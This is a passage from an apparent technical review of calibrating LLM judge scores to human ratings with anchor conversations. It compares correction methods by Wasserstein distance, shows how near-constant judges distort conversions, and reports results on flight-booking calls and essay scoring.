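where $j_{(i)}$ and $h_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores in each list.

If people rate three conversations 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives each a 5, the distance is $(2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1$. If the judge gives them 5, 3 and 4, the distance is 0 even though every score is wrong, because sorting discards which conversation got which score. A program that randomly shuffled the human scores among the conversations would also have a distance of 0, so the distance has to be reported alongside a correlation.

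A method can also have a low average error and still produce the wrong distribution of scores. In the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, a method based on rated examples had the lowest median error, 0.52 on a five-point scale, but quantile matching came closer to the human distribution, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.26 compared with 0.31 for the example-based method.

### Results with 8, 32 and 128 anchors

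Züfle and colleagues either drew the anchor conversations at random or optimized the choice. To optimize it, a program tried 1,000 random subsets and kept the one that gave the lowest average distance for the other judges, leaving out the judge under test. The table gives the average distance from the human scores on conversations outside the anchor set:

| Correction | Random: 8 / 32 / 128 | Optimized: 8 / 32 / 128 |
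|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| matching mean and standard deviation | 0.64 / 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.48 / 0.46 |
| line with the lowest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.42 |
| line with the lowest squared error | 0.73 / 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.58 / 0.64 |

With 32 optimized anchors, matching lowered the distance from 0.69 to 0.48, and a line fitted to minimize the Wasserstein distance directly lowered it to 0.41. The researchers still recommend matching for new judges because it needs only a formula. Matching the lowest and highest scores instead raised the distance to 0.81, probably because that line depends on a few extreme conversations.

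These distances only make sense as points on the judges' scale from 0 to 10, where the human scores average about 7.85 with a standard deviation of 0.94. If human scores follow a bell curve, a judge that gave every conversation the median human score would be about 0.75 away from the human distribution. The uncorrected judges were barely closer, at 0.69.

Some of the remaining distance is probably due to whole-number scores. A linear conversion can shift and stretch a judge's scores, but it leaves gaps between them. If a judge's whole-number scores have a standard deviation of 1, the converted scores lie 0.94 points apart, and the gaps alone leave a distance of roughly 0.24, a quarter of that spacing.

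Optimizing the anchor set requires human scores for a large pool of conversations. A team that can collect only 32 ratings should expect the random-anchor result, which is 0.51 with matching. Calls in the published anchor set average 33.3 minutes, so each new judge has to process almost 18 hours of conversation. The set's human scores run from 0.641 to 0.996, so it contains none of the unsuccessful calls, and the line has to be extrapolated for bad conversations.

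Thirty-two conversations are enough to set a scale but too few to show whether a judge is good. The correlation between unrelated scores over 32 items has a standard deviation of 0.18, so even a correlation of 0.32 could arise by chance. For a judge with that correlation, the random choice of anchor conversations would also shift the converted average by about 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, one fifth of the human standard deviation. Small differences between chatbots scored by different judges are therefore weak evidence that one chatbot is better.

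### A constant judge breaks the formula

Because the slope is positive, the line keeps the order of the conversations, including ties, so it can't improve the rank correlation.

If the judge gives every anchor conversation the same score, $s_j$ is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Fitting a line by minimizing the Wasserstein distance still has a solution, which moves the constant score to the median human score. This gives a better constant, as does the regression on a constant grammar score.

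A near-constant judge is more dangerous because the formula still returns numbers. Suppose a judge gives 31 of the 32 anchor conversations an 8 and one a 7. Its mean is 7.97 and its standard deviation is 0.174, so the slope is $0.094/0.174 = 0.54$ per point:

| Judge's score | Converted score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.34 |

A one-point deduction now moves a conversation from slightly above average to far below anything in the anchor set, and a 9 falls outside the scale. On a second run, the judge might well have given that conversation an 8 too, which would have made conversion impossible.

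Expected scores avoid the division by zero, but the conversion still stretches small differences. If a judge's expected scores all lie near 8 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope is 9.4, and a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.19, twice the human standard deviation. The stretching is useful if the small differences follow quality. If they are noise, the converted scores will still spread over the whole human range and may have a Wasserstein distance near 0, but they will contain no information about the conversations. A team should therefore check $s_j$ and the judge's correlation with human ratings before converting the scores.

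Methods that convert ranks have a similar weakness. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a judge's scores to each user, using that user's ratings from other conversations. One version shifts the judge's average to match the user's, and the other applies quantile matching to a group of turns. If the judge gives every turn the same score, the result of quantile matching depends on how the program ranks ties. If it ranks tied turns by their position in the file, the constant score becomes a full range of ratings in an arbitrary order.

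### Transfer to flight bookings

Züfle and colleagues then applied their converted judges to a different kind of conversation, using the Voice Arena Goal Dataset. It contains 200 phone-style conversations, averaging about five minutes, in which a caller books a flight for two people or moves one passenger to another flight. The other speaker is a human agent or a voice system from Google, OpenAI, xAI or Inworld. For each task, raters compared the five versions in pairs and chose which speaker handled the task better and which sounded more human.

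The lines fitted on CANDOR brought the judges' scores much closer to one another. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between two judges:

| Dimension | Raw scores | Mean and standard deviation matched | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| sounding human | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| handling the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The distances between judges fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. This shows that the judges' scores are now similar, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. A linear conversion that halves every difference between scores also halves the distance between two judges, and one with a slope near 0 would remove almost all of it. There are no human scores on the 0–1 scale to check the converted scores against, because the raters only compared conversations.

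Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, explains why such a transfer is risky. Exam providers compare groups of students through questions that both groups answer, and these shared questions have to be a small version of the whole test. In Kolen's example, two groups are equally good overall, but one gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another, while the other group does the reverse. If three quarters of the shared questions are of one type, the group that is better at that type appears five percentage points better overall. In the same way, an anchor set of small talk will give the wrong line for a judge that is lenient about small talk and strict about bookings.

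Calibration could not improve the judges' rankings either, and these were poor. Choosing the shorter conversation matched the raters' majority on the task in 65.0% of pairs, compared with 84.2% for a human rater. No judge beat the 65.0% baseline. Qwen2.5-Omni with transcripts came closest at 64.7%, but this figure averages its accuracies with transcripts from two speech recognition programs, which differed by about 17 points. On sounding human, only Phi-4 with audio beat the baseline, by 67.2% to 60.4%, and human raters reached 86.7%.

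Qwen3-Omni with audio did worse than chance, at 38.4% on the task and 37.9% on sounding human. Always choosing the longer conversation would give 35.0% and 39.6%. Length may explain part of these results, though the study did not test this. Longer transcripts were associated with success in CANDOR, whereas a long booking call often means trouble, so a judge that favors long conversations would score well on the anchor set and then rank the bookings in the wrong order.

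Transcripts also leave out much of what makes a speaker sound human. In *Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems*, Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared speech measurements from a larger set of Voice Arena calls with those from successful CANDOR calls. Similarity in the lengths of syllable-like units had a rank correlation of 0.50 or 0.62 with listeners' preferences, depending on the reference. A measure based on the meaning of the replies had a correlation of 0.08 or −0.24.

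### Severity, compression and ranking in essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit, separates *severity* (how far a judge's average score is from people's), *scale compression* (scoring weak work too high and strong work too low) and ranking. With anchors, adding a constant to the judge's scores corrects severity, and a steeper line can correct compression if the compression is even across the scale. Neither correction changes the ranking. The audit used student essays, so the size of its effects may not carry over to dialogue.

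Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below.

Compression was less consistent. The audit used four sets of English essays, each with two human raters. It grouped the essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater, which avoids the statistical artefact in the Brazilian figures. The judges compressed the scale on two sets, showed no such pattern on a third, and stretched it on the fourth.

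The audit also tested anchors on the Brazilian essays. Without correction, the judges' average root-mean-square error was 191 points. Shifting each judge's scores by a constant lowered it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, matching the mean and standard deviation gave 154, and quantile matching gave 178. Quantile matching had done well in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, but that comparison used a five-point scale. Albano notes that quantile matching has to estimate a value for every point on the scale, which makes it more sensitive to a small sample.

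Most of the error remained because the judges disagreed with people about individual essays. This matters most when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by people but failed by the most severe of the cheap judges. Calibration with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that people had failed, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from people's.

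An anchor set can also be reused whenever a provider updates a model. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points, which a school could have mistaken for a decline in its students' writing. Rescoring 20 anchor essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit. The fifth and smallest change, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays.
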